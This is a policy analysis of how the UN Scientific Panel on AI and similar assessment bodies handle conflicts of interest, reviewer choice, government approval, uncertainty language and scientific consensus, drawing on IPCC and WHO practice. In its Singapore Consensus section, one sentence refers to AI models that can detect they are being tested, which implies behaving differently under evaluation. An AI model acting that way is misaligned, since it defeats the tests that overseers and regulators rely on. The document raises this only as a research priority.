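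The IPCC's disclosure form covers some ties that an AI researcher might overlook, such as travel funding and non-financial support like equipment and facilities, which would include free computing power. The policy excludes past interests that can no longer affect behaviour and possible future ones, such as a job the expert hopes to apply for one day, though a pending job application counts. AI researchers often move between universities and companies, so an AI body should probably also ask about jobs held in the previous few years and any shares the expert kept after leaving.

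### Four sets of rules

The IPCC's authors are volunteers. The task group that proposed its conflict-of-interest policy rejected the rules that international organisations apply to salaried staff, because it thought they might discourage scientists from taking part. Authors therefore submit their disclosure forms in confidence, and the leaders of their working group decide whether a conflict exists. Difficult cases go to a committee of the IPCC's senior elected officials and two legal experts from UN agencies. An expert can usually resolve a conflict by selling an investment or staying out of the relevant discussions. In exceptional cases, the committee can let an author with an unresolved conflict continue if nobody else could make the same contribution, but it must then publish the conflict and its reasons.

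The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses more. It assesses interests before an expert starts work, and its declaration form (WHO (2020)) lists three ways to deal with a significant one. The expert may take part fully while the WHO discloses the interest, stay out of the part of the meeting that the interest concerns, or not take part at all. The other participants hear about significant interests at the start, and the final report summarizes them. The WHO must also post proposed advisers' names and short biographies for at least two weeks, well before the first meeting, which gives the public a chance to object (WHO (2014)).

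The European Medicines Agency goes furthest in disclosure, publishing individual experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database. The July critique from Umeå University, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), contrasted this approach with the WHO's and the IPCC's practices.

The WHO's cancer agency, IARC, can bring in someone with a conflict of interest as an "invited specialist" who answers questions and contributes expertise. That person may not chair the meeting, draft text that interprets the cancer data or take part in classifying the substance.

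| Body | Who sees an expert's interests? | What happens if there is a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its officials, in confidence | The expert gives up the interest or stays out of some decisions, with rare public exceptions |
| WHO | Its staff and the other participants; the public sees a summary | Disclosure, partial exclusion or total exclusion |
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone | Limits depend on the interest; drug company employees cannot sit on its scientific committees |
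| IARC | Its staff and the other participants; the public sees relevant interests | The expert may advise but not help to decide |

### Does any of this work?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it can backfire. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive suggested about $24 on average, while those who kept it secret suggested about $20. The volunteers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate. Scientists who know the subject can discount a colleague's opinion better than the volunteers could discount their advisers', but the ministers who read the scientists' report may not be able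 to.

Recusal, in which an expert stays out of a particular decision, suits a committee that votes on one drug at a time. An AI assessment is harder to divide, because one paragraph about what current models can do may draw on evidence from five companies. Committees have also used recusal so little that it is hard to say how well it works. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of advisers to the American drug regulator between 2001 and 2004. At least one adviser disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only about 1% of the advisers stepped aside.

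Lurie and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the regulator had excluded every voter with a conflict. The votes would usually have been less favourable to the drug under review, but none of the outcomes would have changed. Exclusion may matter more on the UN Panel, which decides by consensus rather than majority vote.

In 2014 Genevieve Pham-Kanter reported on 15 years of votes by the same regulator's advisers. Advisers with financial ties only to the company seeking approval voted for its product about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for those with no ties. Advisers who also had ties to competitors showed no such tendency. So a professor with money from one AI developer may be a greater worry than a colleague with money from four. But ties to several developers might not cancel out in AI. A drug's competitors gain when it fails, whereas a finding that advanced models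 are dangerous could hurt every company that makes them.

A European Commission regulation (2025) bars employees and contractors of companies that provide AI systems from the scientific panel that helps enforce the EU's AI Act. The regulation also requires panel members to declare interests of close family that could affect their independence, and it allows the Commission's AI Office to dismiss members who break the rules.

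The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) doubts that even this is enough. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, which makes it "impossible" to manage conflicts actively. It also warns that companies could challenge the panel's decisions in court. Such a challenge succeeded in medicine in March 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal to authorise a treatment for alcohol dependence because an expert who had advised on it was also working on a rival product.

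But if industry funding is as widespread as the ICCL says, strict exclusion would leave few people who know how advanced models work. During negotiations over the UN Panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise in which companies would have their own advisory council and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. IARC's rule is stricter and seems a better model for disputed findings about a company's product. Under such a rule, the company's engineers could explain how they ran a test and correct factual errors, then leave the room while others decide what the test proves.

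### What the UN Panel discloses

The UN General Assembly required every candidate for the UN Panel to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and required members to keep disclosing them. A draft from the United Nations (2025) had only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. During the negotiations, governments made disclosure compulsory in a later draft, but that draft dropped the three adjectives, which made the scope of the duty less explicit.

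The resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations or specify how to handle a member's conflict of interest. It bars UN employees from membership and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Members also serve as UN "experts on mission", who promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. This promise covers direct orders but does little about the subtler influence of a salary or a grant.

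Oweke reports that governments broadly agreed the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke doubts that it can be, because four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, which develops its own AI models. Several other members founded or run smaller AI companies.

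These ties are public because they are jobs. The Panel could bar the four employees of American technology companies from decisions about advanced models and still have 36 members to make them. Readers know much less about the professors' research grants, consulting fees and investments.

The Panel's funding raises similar questions. The Assembly wanted voluntary contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency". The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) names the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without them. It does not state the amounts or conditions, or distinguish cash from in-kind support.

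The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies also has several roles. It coordinates the Panel's secretariat and handles its fundraising. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that the office was also one of three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates, and that the United States objected to "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted to put this office in charge of the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates. The UN says in its FAQ that the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work.

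### Proposals from Umeå

Tucker and colleagues stressed that these gaps were not evidence that anyone had captured the Panel. They asked it to publish every member's full declaration of interests and the size and conditions of every donor's contribution. Because they considered disclosure insufficient, they also called for a permanent conflict-of-interest committee, rules on recusal, and balanced author teams.

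Two further proposals are for governments and the UN to carry out. Donors would pay into a common pool, so that no country's money was tied to a particular piece of work, and the UN would separate the scientists more clearly from the secretariat.

Publishing each donor's contribution would be easy and is hard to argue against, given the resolution's wording. Publishing every member's finances is more contentious because it could put off the volunteers the IPCC worried about losing. The Panel could publish the name of each company or funder, the type of tie and a rough range for its value, but keep exact sums confidential. The critique itself includes useful disclosures. It mentions Dignum's earlier UN role, and its publisher, Tech Policy Press, adds that it has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

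### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident, the British news outlet Byline Times questioned the Panel's independence in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). The article reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation.

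An acknowledged conflict does not mean that the Panel changed a finding to please anyone. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), the UN assessed members' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal. That account can be true even though the Panel acknowledged conflicts, since a body that handles conflicts properly will have some to acknowledge. But the public has no list of who stepped aside from which discussion, so it can't check whether the safeguards were applied to the brief.

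A tie to a donor who invests in a company is also more remote than a job at the company, and it is harder to tell which way it might bias a reviewer. Suppose a wealthy investor owns part of an AI developer and also funds a safety institute, whose director sits on an assessment body. Alarming findings might reduce the value of the investment, or they might bring the institute more grants. They might also help the developer, if they led to rules that kept out smaller competitors. Readers need to know about such a tie, but they can't infer from it what the director will conclude.

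### One expert, several posts

Yoshua Bengio's roles show how conflicts can arise even when each appointment makes sense. Besides chairing the International AI Safety Report and co-chairing the UN Panel, he sits on the EU's scientific panel and advises the Canadian government. Kahl traced these roles through official records and found no renewal of Bengio's term as Chair of the Safety Report after 31 March 2026, four weeks after the UN Panel's election.

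In April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded in Quebec. Mila would employ researchers and writers for the Safety Report, who would answer to the report's Chair. The government assessed possible conflicts of interest, as the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked it to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required the government only to confirm that the assessment existed.

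Three months later, Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. By February 2026 the fund was supporting 60 projects, including one led by Bengio at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. Answering another question in the Lords, the government said the grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months and went to LawZero itself. It also said the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions".

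That answer rules out the most serious suspicion, that Bengio helped choose LawZero's project. The government did not answer the part of the question about which interests board members had declared and whether anyone had stepped aside. It is also unclear whether the board advised on the fund's priorities before the first call for applications, which came out the day the government announced the board.

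Kahl directs these questions at the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. Governments have good reason to want one of the world's leading AI researchers, and none can supervise the others' appointments. Kahl suggests that each institution consider an expert's other posts where they affect the job it is offering.

Before the IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy, it was advised to ask, among other things, how far people would be reviewing their own work or their employer's. The UN Panel cites the Safety Report, so Maria Ressa or a vice-chair could take charge of any passage that evaluates that report or research by LawZero and Mila. Bengio could still explain that work to the other members.

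### Choosing the reviewers

The UN chose the Panel's 19 women and 21 men from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, and the members come from all five UN regions. Regional balance brings in people who know how AI systems perform in their own languages and institutions, but it does not ensure independence from companies. Tadesse, for example, is an Ethiopian who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

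Most members are computer scientists, although the Panel also includes a philosopher, a physician and a specialist in children's rights. The July report makes claims about jobs, wages and productivity, but only one member's profile, that of Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, mentions work as an economist. Outside reviewers could fill such gaps without a change to the Panel's membership.

For each important paper, the body could choose one reviewer who knows the method in detail, one from another discipline and one who knows the people or places its conclusion is about. A paper on whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Kiswahili might go to a machine learning researcher, a doctor and a Kiswahili-speaking health worker. At least two of the three should have no tie to the company that built the chatbot. The body should also pay for translation for good reviewers who don't work in English.

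A similar rule should apply to AI reviewers. If a paper concerns the developer of the commercial model that a body uses to check papers, the body should check that paper with another company's model.

### Paying reviewers

WHO pays its expert advisers' travel costs and a daily allowance but no fee, according to its *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees*. Unpaid work is easier for a professor with a secure salary than for a researcher on short contracts or a doctor who loses a day's income. It also favours company employees, whose employers may gladly give them the time.

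Paying reviewers speeds up reviews modestly. In an experiment with 1,500 referees at the Journal of Public Economics, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor found that paying $100 for meeting a four-week deadline cut the median review time by about eight days, compared with the deadline alone. At the medical journal Critical Care Medicine, offering $250 raised the share of invitees who agreed to review from 48% to 53%, and their reviews arrived about a day sooner. Review quality did not noticeably change in either trial.

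The stronger argument for paying reviewers is that it widens the choice of reviewers and lets the body ask for more work, such as checking code. At $500 a day, the 225 person-days needed to review 50 important papers would cost $112,500. The money should come from a general fund, and the fee should be the same whatever the reviewer concludes. If the developer paid the reviewer directly, the fee would create a conflict of interest.

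### Signed or anonymous?

A reviewer who signs a report is accountable for it, and readers can look up the reviewer's ties. But a young researcher who hopes for a job at an AI company, or needs its permission to study a model, may hesitate to criticise it by name. In a 1999 trial at the BMJ, a medical journal, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues told some reviewers that their names would be shown to the authors. The two groups' reviews were about equally good, but 35% of the reviewers who would be named declined to review, compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous.

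A body could ask reviewers to sign their reviews but let them refuse. It would still need to know who the anonymous reviewers were, check their declarations of interest and publish any relevant tie beside the review, for example "has received research funding from a competitor". In a small field, even that might identify someone, so the body would sometimes have to use a vaguer description.

Hiding the author's name can matter more. In 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues reported sending one economics paper to hundreds of reviewers under different names. 65% of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw only the name of a little-known author, compared with 23% when they saw only the name of his co-author, a Nobel laureate. A famous AI company may benefit from the same deference. System cards can't be anonymous, but the body could remove the company's name from a plan for a new test before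 sending it to reviewers.

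## What makes an assessment credible to governments and the public?

An accurate, well-reviewed report can still have no effect if officials feel that outsiders wrote it without consulting them, or if they find nothing in it that helps with the decision they have to make. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) argues that science is more likely to influence action if it is credible, legitimate and salient at the same time.

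*From regional climate models to usable information* defines these terms. Credible information meets scientists' standards of plausibility and technical adequacy. Legitimate information comes from a fair process that considers the values and interests of the people it concerns. Salient (roughly, useful) information is relevant to its users' needs. Information has to be good enough in all three respects, however good it is in any one.

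### When one quality costs another

Suppose the UN Panel wants to assess whether AI models help novices make biological weapons. A few specialists who have seen the companies' confidential tests could write the most credible report. But they might all come from two or three countries, and other governments could dismiss the report as those countries' opinion. The Panel could gain legitimacy by inviting every government to comment, but the companies might replace the models before all the comments arrived. A plain yes or no published within a week would be useful to ministers, but it would probably overstate the evidence.

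Some measures make an assessment both more accurate and more trusted. For example, a Kiswahili-speaking health worker who reviews a paper on medical chatbots may find errors that a computer scientist would miss, and their involvement gives East African governments more reason to trust the result.

According to *Volcano alert level systems*, Cash and colleagues drew on more than 30 case studies. Case studies can show that there is a trade-off between speed and legitimacy, but not how much legitimacy a body gains from a month's delay.

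### Three roles for governments

At the IPCC, governments approve the summary line by line with the authors. The social scientist Kari De Pryck, who observed IPCC meetings from 2014 to 2022, describes in *Governmental approval* what happens when a delegation objects. The chair may send the dispute to an informal huddle or to a formal contact group, led by one delegate from a richer country and one from a poorer country. If delegates can't reach a compromise, the summary can record the disagreement, for example in a footnote, or governments can agree to delete the passage. Delegations dislike being named in the summary, so they usually ask for their reservations to appear in the minutes instead.

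In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a weaker role for governments. Independent experts would write the annual report, and a council of 40 member states would review it. Any member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. Morse and colleagues accepted this departure from the IPCC's consensus rule because AI changes quickly and a yearly report leaves little time to negotiate.

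The plan would give governments more power than the footnotes suggest, because the report as a whole would also need approval from two-thirds of a council of states. Fourteen states voting together could block it. The UN General Assembly did not create such a council, and the UN Panel publishes without any government's approval.

| Role for governments | What can one objecting government do? | Main benefit | Main cost |
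|---|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line approval (IPCC) | Hold up a sentence until the meeting finds wording it accepts | Governments share responsibility for the text | Slow, and sensitive passages may disappear |
| Footnotes and votes (Morse and colleagues) | Publish its dissent, but not change the text alone | Readers see who disagrees | A large bloc can rewrite or block the report |
| No approval (UN Panel) | Criticise the report after publication | Scientists control the text and can publish quickly | Governments can more easily disown the findings |

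National ties can still influence a report when governments don't have to approve it. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that a report can become biased when its authors and a government share a nationality. The UN Panel reduces this risk by allowing at most two members per nationality, but its 40 members still have home governments that may fund their laboratories.

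### What approval does to the text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts and final versions of eight IPCC summaries from two assessments. Each summary grew by between 17% and 53% from the draft that governments reviewed to the final text. The paper also classified all 886 changes to one of them, the 2014 summary on impacts. The summary's writers made 598 of these changes in response to written comments before delegates met, and these changes mostly improved clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The other 288 came during the meeting and more often concerned policy relevance, added examples or shifted the emphasis.

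So about two-thirds of the changes did not require a meeting. This supports using a written comment round for an AI body, though a count of changes gives a corrected comma the same weight as a dropped conclusion. The summary's writers may also have taken the written comments more seriously because they knew they would soon face the delegates. Christopher Field, one of the study's authors, had co-chaired the working group that produced the summary.

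Most of the losses involved politically sensitive material. The 2014 summary on mitigation lost three figures that showed emissions by region or income group, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The synthesis report lost a box on information relevant to the UN climate treaty. In 2023, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Saudi Arabia opposed a line from Finland that named fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and the line did not appear in the summary.

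Well-prepared authors can resist such pressure. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on cumulative emissions that implied a fixed budget for carbon dioxide. *Changing climate change* reports that the authors had heard about the objections in advance and made sure that each sentence on the subject in their chapter of the full report was backed up. The passage was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. Mach and colleagues' figures show that the findings on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275.

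In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims. They found that the IPCC's summaries for policymakers leaned towards the more severe end of the longer technical summaries, mostly by emphasising larger impacts within the accepted ranges. This is the opposite of the common complaint that governments water down the science. Newspapers leaned further towards the severe end. Authors and governments produce the policymaker summaries together, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the shift. It also can't detect omissions, such as a missing figure on which countries emit most.

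Peer review also has a mixed effect on clarity. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, co-written by a former IPCC lead author, suggests that repeated criticism teaches authors to avoid clear statements. However, Mach and colleagues found that four of the eight summaries became easier to read, on a standard measure based on word and sentence length.

Comparisons between countries, such as a table of serious incidents by the developer's home state, would probably be the parts of an AI assessment most vulnerable to deletion. A body that adopted line-by-line approval should keep such tables in the main report, where delegates could not delete them.

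### Does approval commit a government?

IPCC leaders have often claimed that governments co-own the findings once they approve them. De Pryck writes that diplomats generally expect approved statements not to be disputed in other negotiations, and campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court.

A government that has approved an assessment's summary can still distance itself from the findings. In 2018 the United States joined in approving the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that approval did not mean endorsement of all its findings. Later that year the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a proposal for the UN climate conference to "welcome" the report.

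Approval by one ministry also doesn't mean that other politicians know what the summary says. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that British members of parliament underestimated how soon global emissions had to peak, even though the British government had approved the IPCC's summaries.

Nobody can test whether governments would have ignored the IPCC's reports without government approval of the text. The evidence suggests that approval makes findings harder to attack but doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. An AI body could get much of the benefit more easily by inviting written comments, publishing its replies, and letting any government add a signed footnote, though governments with no power over the text might feel less bound by it.

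### Putting a number on "likely"

A government also needs to know how sure the scientists are. Since 2010 the IPCC has used two scales to express this. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and on how well that evidence agrees (low, medium or high). Scientists use the likelihood scale for findings to which they can attach a probability.

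| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors normally use a likelihood term only if their confidence is high or very high. Otherwise a precise-looking probability could conceal weak evidence.

Fixed terms for confidence don't prevent empty statements. The InterAcademy Council criticised some IPCC authors in 2010 for attaching "high confidence" to claims too vague to refute. An AI panel could have very high confidence that AI "may change how some people work", but a labour minister would learn nothing from that.

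Readers also misunderstand the IPCC's probability terms. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked more than 10,000 volunteers in 24 countries to read sentences from an IPCC report, in 17 languages, and estimate the probabilities its authors had meant. Their answers were consistently closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions allow. Most read "very likely", which means at least 90%, as around 70%.

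When the sentence included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", the volunteers' estimates came closer to the intended meaning and they distinguished better between the terms. Interpretations also became more alike across languages, which matters for a UN body that publishes in six languages. In an earlier experiment with 223 Americans, Budescu and colleagues found that people's views on climate change influenced how they read the words, but adding numbers helped whatever their views.

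### A finding of the UN Panel, rewritten

The United Nations' preliminary report describes the speed of AI progress in three ways. In the introduction, the Panel writes that measurements "show accelerating AI capabilities". The executive summary limits this to "some areas", and a later chapter calls progress "potentially accelerating". A reader can't tell whether the Panel thinks the acceleration is established, partial or only possible.

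The later chapter relies on two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests, rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards. METR's measure tracks the length of software and research tasks that AI agents can complete. That length doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since. In calibrated language, the finding might read as follows.

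> *This illustration is not the Panel's wording or judgement.* From 2022 to early 2026, leading AI models' improvement on widely used tests did not slow (high confidence: robust evidence, high agreement). It sped up during 2024 (medium confidence: medium evidence, high agreement). These tests mainly cover exam questions and computer tasks, and do not measure how fast AI improved at other work.

The second sentence gets only medium confidence because the two measures may overlap. A model that became much better at programming could improve on both. The rewritten finding gives no likelihood, because that would require calculating a probability. If a statistical analysis found an 80% chance that the speed-up was more than random variation, the authors could call it "likely (66–100%)".

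Calibrated language would also help the people who publicise a report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in its report that evaluation methods and governance frameworks "are not keeping pace". On the web page that presents the report, the Panel's central warning is that safeguards "cannot keep pace", which goes beyond describing the present and implies that nothing can be done.

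### Does hearing about consensus change minds?

Psychologists have tested how people respond to reports of scientific agreement mostly with climate change. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, some of whom read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect. It raised their own belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and did not directly increase support for public action. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimates would move by about nine points and the beliefs by one or two.

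Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022, when they combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Telling people about the scientific consensus raised their perception of that consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and their belief in the scientific facts by 0.12.

Such a message can still change behaviour when the action is simple and the source is local. In the Czech Republic, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. In a separate sample of 2,101 members of the public, the most common guess at that figure was 50%. The researchers told a random group the true figure, and vaccination in that group rose by about four percentage points, a difference that persisted over nine months.

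### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Scientists usually lose little trust when they express uncertainty as a range. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers who saw a range around a number recognised that the number was uncertain, but their trust in it and its source fell only slightly, if at all. Trust fell more when readers saw a vague verbal warning, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower.

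However, candour can make people less willing to follow advice in the short term. In experiments by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, people who read an open account of a COVID-19 vaccine's drawbacks became less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it reduced trust.

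Overconfidence can also reduce trust later. In a British trial with 328 adults, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues announced a new vaccine either with certainty or with an acknowledgment of uncertainty, then gave everyone information that contradicted the announcement. People who had heard the confident announcement lost more trust in the vaccine. An AI panel that revises its findings every year should expect to contradict itself sometimes, so this result is a reason to acknowledge uncertainty from the start.

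Disagreement among experts is harder to communicate than a numerical range. In a 2020 review of research on uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that conflict between scientists was the kind of uncertainty most likely to reduce trust or belief when reported. Presentation can also make experts seem more divided. The psychologist Derek Koehler found this effect when he showed people exact counts of how many economists held each view on a question and added one quotation from each side.

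### From climate and vaccines to AI

Budescu's findings probably carry over best, because they concern how people read ordinary words. Someone who reads "very likely" as 70% in a sentence about heatwaves has no obvious reason to read it as 95% in a sentence about AI agents. The experiments on numerical ranges should also carry over fairly well, at least where AI researchers have a sound range to report.

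The consensus experiments are a weaker guide for AI, because their messages summarised decades of research in one figure, and AI has no such figure for most disputed questions. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Telling readers that "about half of researchers" hold a view might not affect them in the same way as telling them that 97% do.

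AI companies employ many of the experts and sell the product, so the public may discount agreement among AI experts more than agreement among climate scientists. But Većkalov and colleagues found that consensus messages worked better on people who had not heard them before. Few people have heard what AI scientists agree on, so messages about that agreement might work better.

An assessment body could test its text before publication by showing two versions of each main finding to a few hundred readers in several countries. It could ask them what probability they thought the finding conveyed, whether they thought the experts agreed, and how much they trusted the source. It should choose the version that readers understand more accurately, even if the other version inspires more trust.

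### Should the experts try to agree?

The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the AI field has many ways to produce evidence and a few to synthesise it, but none to build consensus. According to Bommasani, the International AI Safety Report can identify existing agreement among scientists, but its writers have no time to resolve disagreements.

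The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed on which evaluations qualify. They also disagree about whether the computing power used to train a model is a good way to decide which models the law should cover. Bommasani proposes starting with narrow technical questions like these, and does not expect scientists to settle the broader question of whether governments should regulate AI.

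The proposed trials are modest. NeurIPS could appoint a year-round working group, open a special track for papers that resolve or explain conflicting evidence, and hold debates with surveys before and after the conference. Bommasani anticipates the objection that AI researchers are too divided. The reply is that climate scientists were too, and that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. This is persuasive for questions such as whether a test is reliable, but less so for forecasts of what AI will do in ten years, where researchers have little evidence to converge on.

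The UN Panel, which did not exist when Bommasani wrote, had little time to resolve such disputes before its first report.

A different group has tried to agree on research questions first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) came out of a two-day meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Contributors included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and officials of several government AI institutes. They agreed on which research matters most, such as evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. They describe the result as a scientific consensus on research priorities, not a policy document.

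American and Chinese companies could both sign up to the Singapore process because, as its contributors point out, competitors lose little by sharing research priorities. The process is therefore broader than NAAIMES, which has no Chinese member. But researchers can agree that a question is urgent while expecting opposite answers. A regulator can learn from the document where research on today's evaluations is weak, but not how much to trust a particular result. Yoshua Bengio also sits on the process's steering committee, so its agreement with the Safety Report or the UN Panel is not independent confirmation either.

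Other critics think a scientific body should put less effort into reaching agreement. Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN Panel to document its disagreements instead of smoothing them over. The strongest precedent for their view is the IPCC's 2007 assessment, which projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out the possibility that ice would flow faster from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists could not agree on how to estimate it. The text mentioned the omission, but the main numbers looked complete. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that year that seeking consensus had drawn attention away from the more extreme possibilities. Bommasani acknowledges this danger and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

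De Pryck describes two ideas of consensus within the IPCC. Under the first, participants look for a conclusion that everybody accepts, while under the second they try to represent every serious position. Morse and colleagues favoured the second for the UN's experts, proposing a norm that the experts' annual report include "all credible positions". Somebody would still have to decide which positions were credible. If the test for credibility were too lenient, a company could pay for a study that disputed an inconvenient finding and then demand equal space for it.

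The UN Panel's July report already shows how to map a disagreement well. It cites conservative estimates that put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years, and intermediate forecasts that put national income 5% to 7% higher over the same period. It also cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, whose answers differed mostly because they disagreed about how the economy would absorb AI, not about how fast the technology would advance. A finance minister can learn from this that data on how companies adopt AI might settle the argument, while better forecasts of AI capabilities would not.

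The Panel could treat its own disputes in the same way. Suppose 30 members think that current tests underestimate what AI agents can do and ten think the tests are adequate. The report could give both numbers, each side's main reason, and the experiment most likely to settle the question. Printing the numbers beside the arguments would reduce the false impression of an even split, though Koehler's experiment suggests that some of that impression would remain. Forty appointed members are also not a representative sample of the field, so for the most important disputes the Panel could add a larger survey of the kind Bommasani suggests for NeurIPS.
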